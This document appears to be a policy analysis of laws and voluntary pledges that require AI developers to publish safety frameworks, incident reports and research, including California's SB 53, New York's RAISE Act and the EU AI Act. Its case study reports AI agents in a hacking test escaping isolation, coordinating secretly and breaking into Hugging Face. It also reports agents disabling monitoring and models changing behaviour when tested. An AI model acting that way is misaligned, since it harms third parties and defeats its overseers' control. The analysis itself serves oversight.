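# Legal duties on private AI developers to produce safety information and research, and how they hold up over time

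## What an output obligation is and why it may not last

An output obligation is a legal duty on a private firm to produce something of public value, such as a report, a test result or a piece of research. "Output" here means what the firm must publish or hand over, not the text an AI model generates. Such duties are common outside AI. In the United States, listed companies must publish standardized accounts, factories must report their toxic releases, food makers must label nutrients, and banks must report how they lend to home buyers. Fung, Graham and Weil (2002), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, count these among scores of disclosure systems American lawmakers have created.

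More recently, lawmakers have begun to place similar duties on companies that develop AI, mainly because those companies know things that nobody else does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, notes that the leading developers have the fullest information about their models' capabilities and risks. Regulators, customers and the public need some of that information, but the developers have limited reasons to share it.

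### How it differs from other rules

An output obligation requires a firm to produce something, such as a report or a test result, so a firm that does nothing is in breach, whereas it would comply with a prohibition. The duty is harder to enforce than it looks, because someone has to notice when the output is missing and then judge whether whatever the firm eventually produces is adequate.

A firm that needs a licence must get the government's permission before it builds or sells its product. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considers licences for the most capable AI models and compares them with the approval of medicines, which companies may sell only after proper testing. Licensing often includes an output obligation. A drug company, for example, must produce trial results, and it has a strong incentive to do so because it cannot sell the drug without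 them. An output obligation on its own does not create this incentive.

Liability can force a company to disclose a great deal of information, but only after someone has been harmed and sued. Bommasani and colleagues recount that American tobacco companies had confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research but shared the evidence only under pressure from litigation, which they settled in 1998. A voluntary pledge may promise the same document that a law would require, but the firm can reword the pledge or drop it.

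Statutes do not always fit these categories. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to select job candidates. It is worded as a prohibition on using such a tool without a bias audit from the past year and a public account of the result. In practice it works as an output obligation that an employer can avoid by giving up the tool.

### Four kinds of output

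A developer can owe four kinds of safety-related output. The most familiar is a document, such as a published safety framework that describes how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its models. Documents are easy to require and count, but their weakness is that the developer writes them itself.

Incident reports are documents too, but an event triggers them. A developer might have a fixed number of days to tell a state agency that a model under test had copied itself to outside servers. The developer is usually the first to know of such an event and may be the only one who does, so if it files no reports for a year, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it had no incidents or failed to report them.

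Giving outside testers access shifts the work of producing safety information from the developer to the testers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has piloted "embedded" assessments, in which outside evaluators work within the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes four levels of publicity for such reviews: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. It also describes a possible clause that would let the developer block publication of the findings, though the purpose and dates of the review would still be disclosed. Testers who work without an invitation may lack permission to test at all. Many developers' terms of service forbid safety research on their models, according to Bommasani and colleagues, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking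 for legal protection.

The last kind is research, such as a published study of how to supervise a model that its developer cannot fully trust. The firm has to find out something that nobody yet knows, so a law can more easily require a set amount of effort (money, staff, computing power) than a particular result. For AI, this kind of duty exists mostly in proposals.

### Why firms produce too little on their own

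Developers have a commercial reason to do some safety work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of hallucination, where a model presents invented claims as fact. Unreliable models put customers off, so a developer that solved the problem would take business from its rivals. Trout expects developers to work hard on it even if no law requires them to.

The incentive weakens when the harm falls on people who are not customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this as a market failure: if harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, a company has less reason to spend money preventing them, and the victims bear the losses instead. The incentive is weakest for catastrophic accidents, because they are rare and very uncertain, so work on preventing them gives a firm no dependable advantage over competitors.

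Trout adds that two features of safety research make the problem worse. First, methods for testing or controlling a model are largely ideas and code that rivals can pick up, so the firm that pays for the research gets only part of the benefit. Second, exploratory research is a fixed cost paid up front, the same whether the firm later serves a million customers or a hundred million. As competition divides the market, each firm has less output over which to recover that cost.

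For example, suppose a study costs $10 million and would spare each of five developers $4 million in expected losses, and the public a further $30 million. The study is worth $50 million in total, but no developer will pay for it alone, because it would be spending $10 million to save $4 million. If all five split the bill, each would pay $2 million to save $4 million. But each would do better still if the other four paid, so the study may never happen.

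The theory behind the shortfall is stronger than the evidence on its size. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority, but the survey measures opinion, not spending. Studies of pollution control, which raises similar issues, conflict on whether firms in concentrated markets invest more. Trout argues for a form of compulsory insurance and works for a company that insures AI risks, but the economics of spillovers is standard and does not depend on that remedy.

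*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a compatible result by a different method, using a game-theoretic model in which one firm supplies a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally leads the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. The supplier may invest too little, because the other firms do not pay it for the full benefit of its safety work. Frontier developers are often in the supplier's position, although several also sell products directly to the public.

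A developer may not want to publish safety research it has already done, and the firms with the most worrying results have the most to lose by publishing. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), which concerns models that developers use inside their own companies, points out that a developer may be reluctant to publish stress tests that reveal weak safeguards. Legal exposure adds to the reluctance. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbors, meaning legal protection for firms that report, because firms may otherwise have strong reasons to suppress what they know. In the example above, a developer that expected publication to cost it another $3 million in lost sales and lawsuits would need the study to save it more than $13 million.

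Some of this reticence also serves the public. A detailed account of how a model could help an attacker may itself help one, so the workshop participants favoured tiers of disclosure, with general findings for everyone and sensitive detail only for trusted technical bodies. The overall level of openness is harder to defend. In 2024 the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers on what they disclose, gave them an average of 31% for information about how they reduce risk.

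Bommasani and colleagues argue that a disclosure law can reverse the incentive. If every developer must publish independently verified results, careful developers benefit from the comparison and careless ones attract scrutiny. This seems right, but no firm can bring it about alone, because it cannot compel its rivals to publish and cannot independently verify its own results.

### The parts of a regime

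Drafters of an output obligation must decide which firms it covers, what they owe, who checks the output, what the penalties are for noncompliance, who may enforce the duty, and who may change the terms. Researchers who compare AI laws record much the same items. The coding scheme in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) has fields for who bears each obligation, how binding it is, and which authority, if any, must receive the output.

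Drafters tend to take more care over what a duty requires than over how it will be enforced. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) recommends that policymakers name the statute, rule, budget line or contract clause that will enforce each recommendation, and say who can invoke it. The definition of accountability used in Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) supports this advice. It has three conditions: others can observe what the firm does, a competent body can make the firm justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. A published report meets only the first condition.

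The choices made under each heading separate strong regimes from light-touch ones.

| Part | Strong regime | Light-touch regime |
|---|---|---|
| Which firms it covers | A threshold in the law decides | The firm judges for itself, or volunteers |
| What they owe | The law or a regulator fixes the content | The firm largely writes its own terms |
| Who checks | Someone the firm does not choose | The firm reports on itself |
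| What failure costs | More than compliance would | Little beyond bad publicity |
| Who may enforce | An authority with power to compel, and sometimes other parties | An authority that can ask or publish but seldom compel |
| Who may change the terms | The legislature or the regulator | The firm |

The rows on content, checking and cost define a strong regime. The other rows usually match them but don't have to, and most real laws mix the two columns. Local Law 144 has some strong features. The city's rules fix some of the content, including an "impact ratio", which compares the rate at which a tool selects people from one group with the rate for the group it selects most often, and an independent auditor has to calculate it. But the employer commissions the audit, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers as having "unfettered discretion"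 to decide whether the law covers them. The law also doesn't require employers to act on a disparity the audit reveals.

Other parts of the same law fall somewhere in between, so calling the whole law strong or weak would hide most of what matters about it. A city department enforces the law, with penalties that start at $500 for a first violation (*Designing for Ethical AI*, 2026). The rules also leave important terms open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that they do not settle whether the auditor should examine only the tool or the whole hiring decision that the tool is part of.

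### Two pressures, and what holding steady means

Two pressures can alter a regime after it becomes law. Oversight may weaken because the regulator loses staff, money or legal powers, because it gradually comes to serve the firms it regulates (capture), or because a federal law displaces the state law that created the duty (preemption). The number of independent firms may also fall through mergers or exits (consolidation).

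The conditions that lead firms to supply too little information also make a duty to supply it hard to sustain politically. Fung and colleagues observe that the costs of disclosure fall on a few firms, while the benefits are spread across many consumers, employees and residents, who rarely organize to defend the system. The firms have an ongoing reason to seek looser terms. If a firm took on the duty in exchange for some benefit, that benefit can also lose its value, which is why the British government's *Stakeholder Forum Papers* on television call for broadcasters' benefits to stay proportionate to their obligations.

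The effect of consolidation is less clear. By Trout's reasoning, a firm with a larger market share might do more research without being required to, because it can recover the fixed cost more easily and loses less of the benefit to rivals. But mergers can also hide information. Between 1962 and 1969, mergers absorbed 22% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, and the profits of particular product lines, once visible in the accounts of separate firms, were no longer visible in the accounts of conglomerates. Companies kept publishing financial reports, but the reports contained less information until the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, required companies to report by product line.

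A duty holds steady if it stays on the books, the output keeps arriving, and the output stays useful to the people it is for. A statute can remain in force while the output dwindles or loses its usefulness. Children's programmes on commercial television dwindled in this way. In the first six months of Local Law 144, researchers found only nineteen published audits, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, so the public received very little. That early count does not show how many employers broke the law and how many decided it did not apply to them.

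It is harder to measure whether information is useful than whether it was provided. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, examined eighteen disclosure policies and concluded that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its intended readers. Recent AI models can also detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, as Rost notes, so a developer could publish complete and honest test results and still mislead readers about how the model behaves elsewhere. Rost expects disclosure to lose its value as AI systems become more capable than the people overseeing them, but offers this as a hypothesis, based on one analyst's ratings of six cases.

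Disclosure duties can also improve over time. Congress gave the SEC authority over accounting standards in 1934, but the results were poor for decades. Until 1963, companies did not even have to state which accounting policies they used. The system still improved, usually after a scandal or a crash. Fung and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to investors, who had money at stake and became better organized over time. AI safety information does not yet have a comparable group of users. The people it might protect are mostly third parties, and many of them will never read a safety framework.

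## What the law now requires developers to produce

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to produce safety information. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois became the third state when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks.

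The three state laws are very similar. New York's legislature first passed its own version, which defined large developers by computing power. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's client alert, the governor signed that version in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, then signed the changes in March 2026. The changes replaced the original text with one that follows California's almost word for word in places. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the closer match may make compliance easier for developers that operate in several states.

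### Which firms the laws cover

In all three states the duties fall on frontier developers, the firms that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates (companies under common control) together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a developer with almost no sales of its own can still qualify.

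Developers below the revenue line have to produce much less. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires them to report serious incidents and to publish a short report with each new model. That report has seven items, none of which concerns safety testing: the firm's website, a way to contact the firm, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on its use. A well-funded start-up with few customers could fit this report on one page, even if its model were as capable as any rival's. The clause that sets penalties for failing to publish or report mentions only large developers.

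Fixed thresholds also become outdated as training methods and prices change. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify that a firm meets them. Any change is up to the Legislature.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act has no revenue test. Makers of less powerful general-purpose models must produce documentation but not risk assessments.

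### What they owe, and to whom

The central document in the state laws is a safety framework, which the statutes call a "frontier AI framework". SB 53 lists ten topics for it. They include:

- the capability thresholds at which the developer considers a model potentially catastrophic, and the safeguards it then applies
- how it reviews risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
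- its use of outside assessors
- how it protects unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- how it manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

With each new or substantially modified model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far third-party evaluators were involved. It may put these in a system card, the technical document many developers already issued with new models before any legal requirement.

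Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, because publication at release would not cover models that a developer uses only internally.

The Illinois entries in the table follow the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. That version predates final passage, so details may differ in the signed law. The signed law kept the main duties, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists as frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports, disclosure statements and yearly independent audits. The New York entries follow the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

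| Law | Who owes it | Output | Goes to | How often and by when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Safety framework | Public | Review yearly; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | Transparency report | Public | By the release of a new or substantially modified model |
| | Large frontier developers | Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
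| | All frontier developers | Critical safety incident report | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | The same four outputs | Public, or an office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; the office must agree to any other schedule for summaries |
| | Large frontier developers | Disclosure statement on ownership and contacts | The same office | Before operating in the state; then every two years, or sooner if ownership or details change |
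| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | The same four outputs | Public, or the state emergency agency; incidents also to the Attorney General | Framework from January 2028; incidents within 72 hours |
| | Large frontier developers | Independent audit report | Public and the state, with redactions | Yearly from January 2028; publish within 30 days of receipt |
| | Large frontier developers | Disclosure statement | State emergency agency | From January 2027 |
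| EU AI Act | All makers of general-purpose models | Technical documentation | AI Office, on request; a version for firms that build on the model | Keep up to date |
| | All makers of general-purpose models | Summary of training content | Public | When the model goes on the market |
| | Makers of models with systemic risk | Notice that a model meets the threshold | European Commission | Within two weeks |
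| | Makers of models with systemic risk | Serious incident report | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |

All three states set a shorter deadline for emergencies. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The EU Act also requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them, assess and reduce the risks, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Because these duties are broad, the Commission oversaw the drafting of a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which explains how developers can meet them. Developers that sign the voluntary Code agree to give the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, a safety framework and a report on each systemic-risk model. The Code gives the regulator more information than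 SB 53, which does not require developers to send their frameworks to the state, but it gives the public less because it calls for published summaries only where they are needed to deal with the risks.

Each of the state laws allows a developer to redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

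The states also let developers follow certain federal rules instead of state incident-reporting rules. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal rule that is at least as strict as the state's. If a developer chose to follow that rule, breaching it would count as a breach of state law. But the federal rule need not require reports to California, and SB 53 does not require the developer to forward a copy, so the state could receive no reports even while the duty remained fully in force. New York prevents this by requiring developers to send it copies at the same time as they report to the federal authorities.

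### Three ways to word a duty

The wording of a duty largely determines what a firm can do while still complying. The AI laws contain three kinds of duty: a measurable minimum (a quota), a general standard, and a requirement that the firm write a plan and follow it.

So far, the state laws use numbers mostly for time limits. For example, New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, which is easy to check once someone knows when the 72 hours began. The laws could also set numbers for the safety work itself, such as a minimum of three outside tests per model, but none of them does.

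A developer can meet a duty with a fixed deadline while disclosing very little. In California, an incident report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. A developer can comply by filing four sentences on the fifteenth day, when the report is due. If it later learns more, it "may" amend the report but is not required to.

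California's law also leaves room for interpretation about when the reporting period starts. Suppose that a monitoring alert on March 1 gives engineers good reason to believe a critical safety incident has occurred, and they confirm it on March 20. California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" the incident. If "discovering" means confirming, the report is due on April 4, and a slower investigation would push the deadline back further. New York's period starts once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief, so the report would be due on March 4 however long confirmation takes.

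The EU requirement to maintain an "adequate" level of cybersecurity is a general standard. It covers methods of attack that nobody had thought of when the Act passed, and a developer can't satisfy it by completing a checklist. But the developer decides for itself what is adequate until a regulator or court disagrees. A firm with weak protection and a plausible explanation may be in breach for years before anyone, including the firm, finds out.

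The state laws forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuse a statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time. A developer that underestimates a danger after a poor but sincere assessment would have a defence if a court found its belief reasonable.

### What a self-written framework permits

SB 53's main duty is the remaining type, a plan that the firm writes and must then follow. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and the state can seek a penalty if the developer breaks its own terms. This improves on a voluntary pledge because the developer cannot drop the document and, if it materially changes the terms, must publish the new version and a justification.

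However, the developer largely decides the content. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" the ten topics, but the law does not require the approach to be good. The law refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" without setting any. One topic is the use of third parties to assess risks, but the law does not require a developer to hire them. A developer could fully meet the transparency report's requirement on this point by stating that no third-party evaluators were involved.

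A developer that makes a firmer promise in its framework carries greater legal risk, which gives developers a reason to write vaguely. Suppose Alder promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model and that it will release nothing until it has their results. Birch promises to consider outside testing where it judges it useful. If each releases a model without any outside tests, only Alder has broken the law, although they behaved identically.

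A firm can also change a promise that becomes inconvenient. Suppose Alder's framework bars the release of any model that scores above 50% on a test of how well it can help with biological weapons, and its newest model scores 60%. Releasing the model would breach the framework, but Alder could instead raise the limit to 70%, release the model and publish the new framework with its reasons for the change within 30 days. SB 53 sets no standard that those reasons must meet. The main deterrent is embarrassment, because readers could compare the two versions and see what happened in between.

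This freedom has limits, though they are untested. The penalty clause refers to a "compliant document", so California's Attorney General might argue that a framework with no thresholds, or with thresholds no model could reach, does not qualify. The ban on misleading statements should also stop a firm from describing safeguards it does not use. New York's wording gives its Attorney General somewhat stronger grounds for a challenge, since developers there must describe "in detail" how they "handle" each topic. Birch's single sentence on outside testing would be harder to defend in New York.

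The EU Code of Practice also relies on frameworks that developers write, but the EU AI Act sets a general standard by requiring developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. A signatory uses its framework to show that it meets this standard, and the AI Office can conclude that the framework falls short. SB 53 has no comparable duty to keep risk at an acceptable level. Its preamble states that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but its operative sections do not require it.

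There is a serious argument for California's choice to let developers write their own plans. Developers know more than legislators about how their models fail, and they can improve their plans as quickly as the science improves, whereas tests fixed in a 2025 statute could have been obsolete by 2026. But the preamble also promises "standardized" and "objective" reporting, which the law does not provide by letting each firm set its own terms on ten topics. Readers can compare what developers promise, but they may be unable to compare results, because two firms may define the same danger too differently.

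### The Hugging Face incident as a test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the test involved two models, one of them unreleased. The models escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), they reached its servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability.

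OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the attack to July 11–13. On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, and on July 20, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. METR investigated separately and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents (copies of a model working on their own) had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI later called the episode a "warning shot". None of these accounts mentions an injury or a loss approaching $1 billion.

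SB 53 was in force, so the question in California is whether this was a "critical safety incident". Two of the four kinds the law defines, unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights and loss of control of a frontier model, require death or bodily injury. OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt, so the loss-of-control definition does not apply. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill narrowed certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

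SB 53 also covers harm from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage, through one of several kinds of conduct, including an autonomous cyberattack and a model's escape from its developer's control. The attack on Hugging Face matches the conduct but not the scale. The more natural reading is that a catastrophic risk materializes only when a catastrophe happens, and on that reading no report was due. One could also argue that the risk materialized in a small way and that any resulting harm counts.

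The remaining definition is where the real dispute lies. It applies when a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Each of these conditions is open to argument:

- **Deception.** The unauthorized message board suggests that agents were coordinating outside the controls OpenAI had set. But exploiting a vulnerability to escape is not necessarily deceptive, any more than breaking a window is lying.
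- **The evaluation exception.** OpenAI could point out that all this began in a hacking test. The exception, however, covers tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and a test of hacking skill is not obviously one of those.
- **Increased risk.** Agents that can break into an outside company unprompted look more dangerous than agents that cannot. On the other hand, METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the test was scored, which is some distance from mass harm.

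OpenAI's strongest defence seems to be the absence of clear deception, while the evaluation exception looks like the weakest. A report was arguably due, but the text does not settle whether it was. If it was, OpenAI had until August 4, 15 days after July 20.

California's lawsuit, filed in November 2026, doesn't resolve the question either, because the claims CBS News describes concern public nuisance and unfair competition. A later disclosure may fit the deception definition better. The Associated Press reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI said in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That was ordinary internal use, so the evaluation exception would probably not apply. It would still have to be proven that the agents did this by deception and that it showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

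New York's RAISE Act required nothing in July because it had not taken effect. Had it been in force, whether OpenAI had to report would have depended on the same wording as in California, since the two laws define a critical safety incident identically. Only the deadline would have differed. It would have been July 23, 72 hours after July 20, or possibly earlier if OpenAI already had facts that pointed to its own agents. Illinois uses the same definition, so all three state laws have the same gap. If a model escapes and attacks a third party, but no one is hurt and the damage is not enormous, the duty to report depends on whether the model was deceptive.

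The EU definition of a "serious incident" is broader in that it includes serious harm to property, with no billion-dollar minimum, and harm that a model causes indirectly. It also covers deaths, serious harm to health, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. However, a break-in at a software company is not obviously property damage, and the seriousness of the harm to Hugging Face is open to dispute. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives a stronger reason to think a report is required. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a signatory's model and gives cyberattacks as an example. Counted from July 20, the deadline would be July 25.

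The Act's duties apply to models that a developer places on the EU market, and one of the two models was unreleased. If that model did most of the damage, OpenAI could argue that the Act did not yet cover it. The counter-argument is that the duty to manage systemic risk begins during development, before a model reaches the market, and that the other model also took part. On balance, the case for a mandatory report is stronger under the EU rules than under SB 53, but it depends on reading the Act in light of a voluntary code.

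The public learned of the attack from the companies involved, not through any of these laws. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in because it was the victim, and OpenAI then published its own account. If a similar escape had stayed inside the developer's network, there would have been no outside victim to disclose it.

### What the first year has shown

The public can see only part of what developers have produced under SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. Developers must post frameworks and transparency reports on their own websites. Incident reports and internal-use summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence, and SB 53 exempts both from California's public records law.

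No official count of incident reports is available yet. Cal OES invites developers and members of the public to submit reports through a secure portal, but its page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, gives no count. The first official report is due from January 1, 2027. It will contain only anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents the office has reviewed, so it may give the number of incidents without identifying the developers involved. New York's equivalent begins in 2028, and the Illinois bill schedules its own for 2029.

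It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI filed a report on the Hugging Face attack. Any filing would be confidential, and if OpenAI didn't file, it may have decided that the attack did not meet SB 53's definition. California's Attorney General has described the attack as one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News, but that count is weak evidence about compliance, because an event can be alarming without meeting the definition.

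The public documents are also weak evidence of what the law has changed. According to SB 53's preamble, the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but not all of these were consistent or sufficient. A count of frameworks and system cards in 2026 would therefore mostly include documents that would have existed anyway. A better test would compare their content before and after January 2026 to see whether thresholds became more precise, whether more outside evaluators took part, and whether developers began to hedge promises that the state could now enforce. The 2024 scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index are a rough baseline for this comparison because they predate the law.

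## Voluntary pledges and light-touch regimes

SB 53 lets developers write their own safety frameworks, but California can penalize a large developer that breaks its framework. Many AI pledges carry no such penalty. In 2023 and again in 2026, leading developers signed safety promises at the White House that no regulator or court can enforce. Supporters of light-touch regimes have serious reasons for favouring them, and some evidence now exists on how such promises turn out.

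### The case for light touch

Developers know far more about their models than any regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that officials in technical fields struggle to avoid deferring to the firms they regulate, and that this leads to regulatory capture even without corruption. Ball accepts that the British and American AI safety institutes hired able staff, but he doubts that Congress would pay for a capable regulator. He cites the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips. The controls often had bipartisan support, yet the bureau lacked the money to enforce them properly and relied on outdated computer systems.

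Fixed rules also go out of date quickly. A law that covers every model above a set amount of training computation will cover more firms each year as computing gets cheaper, including firms too small to comply easily. It can also miss models built with new methods. "Reasoning" models, for example, owe much of their ability to extra training after the main run. Ball points out that many thresholds written before these models appeared would not have covered them, although they were plainly among the most capable. The state laws deal with part of this problem by counting the computation used in later fine-tuning.

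Heavy duties can favour large, established firms, because much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a firm's size. If frameworks, tests and audits cost $10 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on them, while one with $100 million spends 10%. The revenue test in the state laws spares smaller developers most of this burden. Ball worries more about other industries seeking protection from AI than about AI companies seeking protection from competitors. He expects lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies to lobby a central regulator for rules that slow competing AI products, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review the output.

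Light-touch regimes may also make firms more candid. A firm will be reluctant to share an embarrassing test result with an agency that might use it in a prosecution. Developers also hesitate to share safety information with each other, because close contact between competitors can breach antitrust law. Ball thinks a neutral private body could collect and pass on such information more easily than a government agency. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced an information-sharing agreement among its members in March 2025.

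These arguments are stronger against detailed technical rules than against duties to disclose. A regulator that knows less than developers has good reason to let them design their own tests and to ask for the results. When developers are candid with a private body, the public benefits only if that body acts on what it learns or shares some of it.

### Ball's proposal for private certification

Ball does not expect goodwill to be enough. He proposes that developers accept outside oversight in exchange for protection from some lawsuits. The scheme would work as follows:

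1. A legislature authorizes a government commission to license private bodies that set safety and security standards for AI. These bodies must have technical and legal credibility and be independent of the industry.
2. A developer can choose to seek certification from one of them. The private body certifies the developer if it meets the standards, and audits it once a year.
3. A certified developer gains a safe harbor from tort liability, the law under which injured people sue for compensation, when someone else misuses its model and causes harm.
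4. The commission periodically audits the private bodies and decides whether to renew their licences.
5. The safe harbor does not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
6. A private body can withdraw the protection from a developer that stops complying.
7. The commission can revoke the licence of a private body that neglects its work, for example by ignoring breaches.

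If a criminal used a certified developer's model to defraud thousands of people, the victims could sue the criminal, but they could sue the developer only if its conduct was bad enough to lose the safe harbor. The safe harbor would not cover harm from the developer's own use of its models. Ball mentions a model that escapes its secure environment and harms outsiders, so OpenAI would have had no protection if Hugging Face had sued it over the July attack. Developers would also remain subject to civil rights and consumer protection laws.

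Developers could shop around for the most lenient private body. To discourage this, Ball proposes that when the commission revokes a body's licence, every developer certified by that body would lose its protection. A careful developer would then have a reason to avoid a lax body, since it could lose its own protection because of another client's disaster. Ball admits that this is a blunt instrument, which could make it hard to use. If one body certified four of the five largest developers, the commission could punish it only by exposing all four to lawsuits, and the developers would know that officials might hesitate to do so.

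The scheme also depends on developers continuing to fear lawsuits. A developer has a strong reason to join if certification costs it $20 million a year and it expects misuse claims to cost an average of $50 million a year without protection. If courts then decide that developers are rarely responsible for what users do, and the expected cost falls to $5 million, the developer saves money by leaving. The oversight would lapse without anyone repealing the law. Ball also expects certification to help developers win corporate customers, which might keep some of them in the scheme.

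Another objection is that victims would bear losses that developers might otherwise have to cover. Ball replies that lawsuits compensate victims inefficiently, since only about half of the money reaches them, and that telephone and electricity companies are not liable when customers misuse their services. He is open to narrower protection. A legislature could limit it to harms below a certain size, or have courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise. Either change would let victims keep more of their rights but give developers less reason to join. SB 813, a California bill, includes a related idea.

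### How AI developers have kept their pledges

The most detailed test of AI pledges covers the commitments companies made to the Biden White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting publicly on safety.

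In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had met each indicator. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, and excluded press reports and leaks.

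The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% across three indicators and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Except for public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence of what they did, and a company may have security reasons for not disclosing how it protects its model weights. Some signatories largely do not develop models, so the commitment hardly applied to them. The scores also do not measure whether the pledge changed companies' behaviour, because a company earned the same point for something it would have done anyway. The study does establish that 18 months after the first companies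 signed, the public could confirm only about half of what the industry had promised.

Wang and colleagues note that the 2023 commitments remained in place after the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which had placed binding requirements on developers, was rescinded. But developers have little reason to withdraw from commitments that carry no monitoring or penalties.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers a longer period, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 for ten developers in October 2023 to 58 for fourteen in May 2024, then fell to about 40 for thirteen in December 2025. In that last round, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, an image-generation company, each scored 14.

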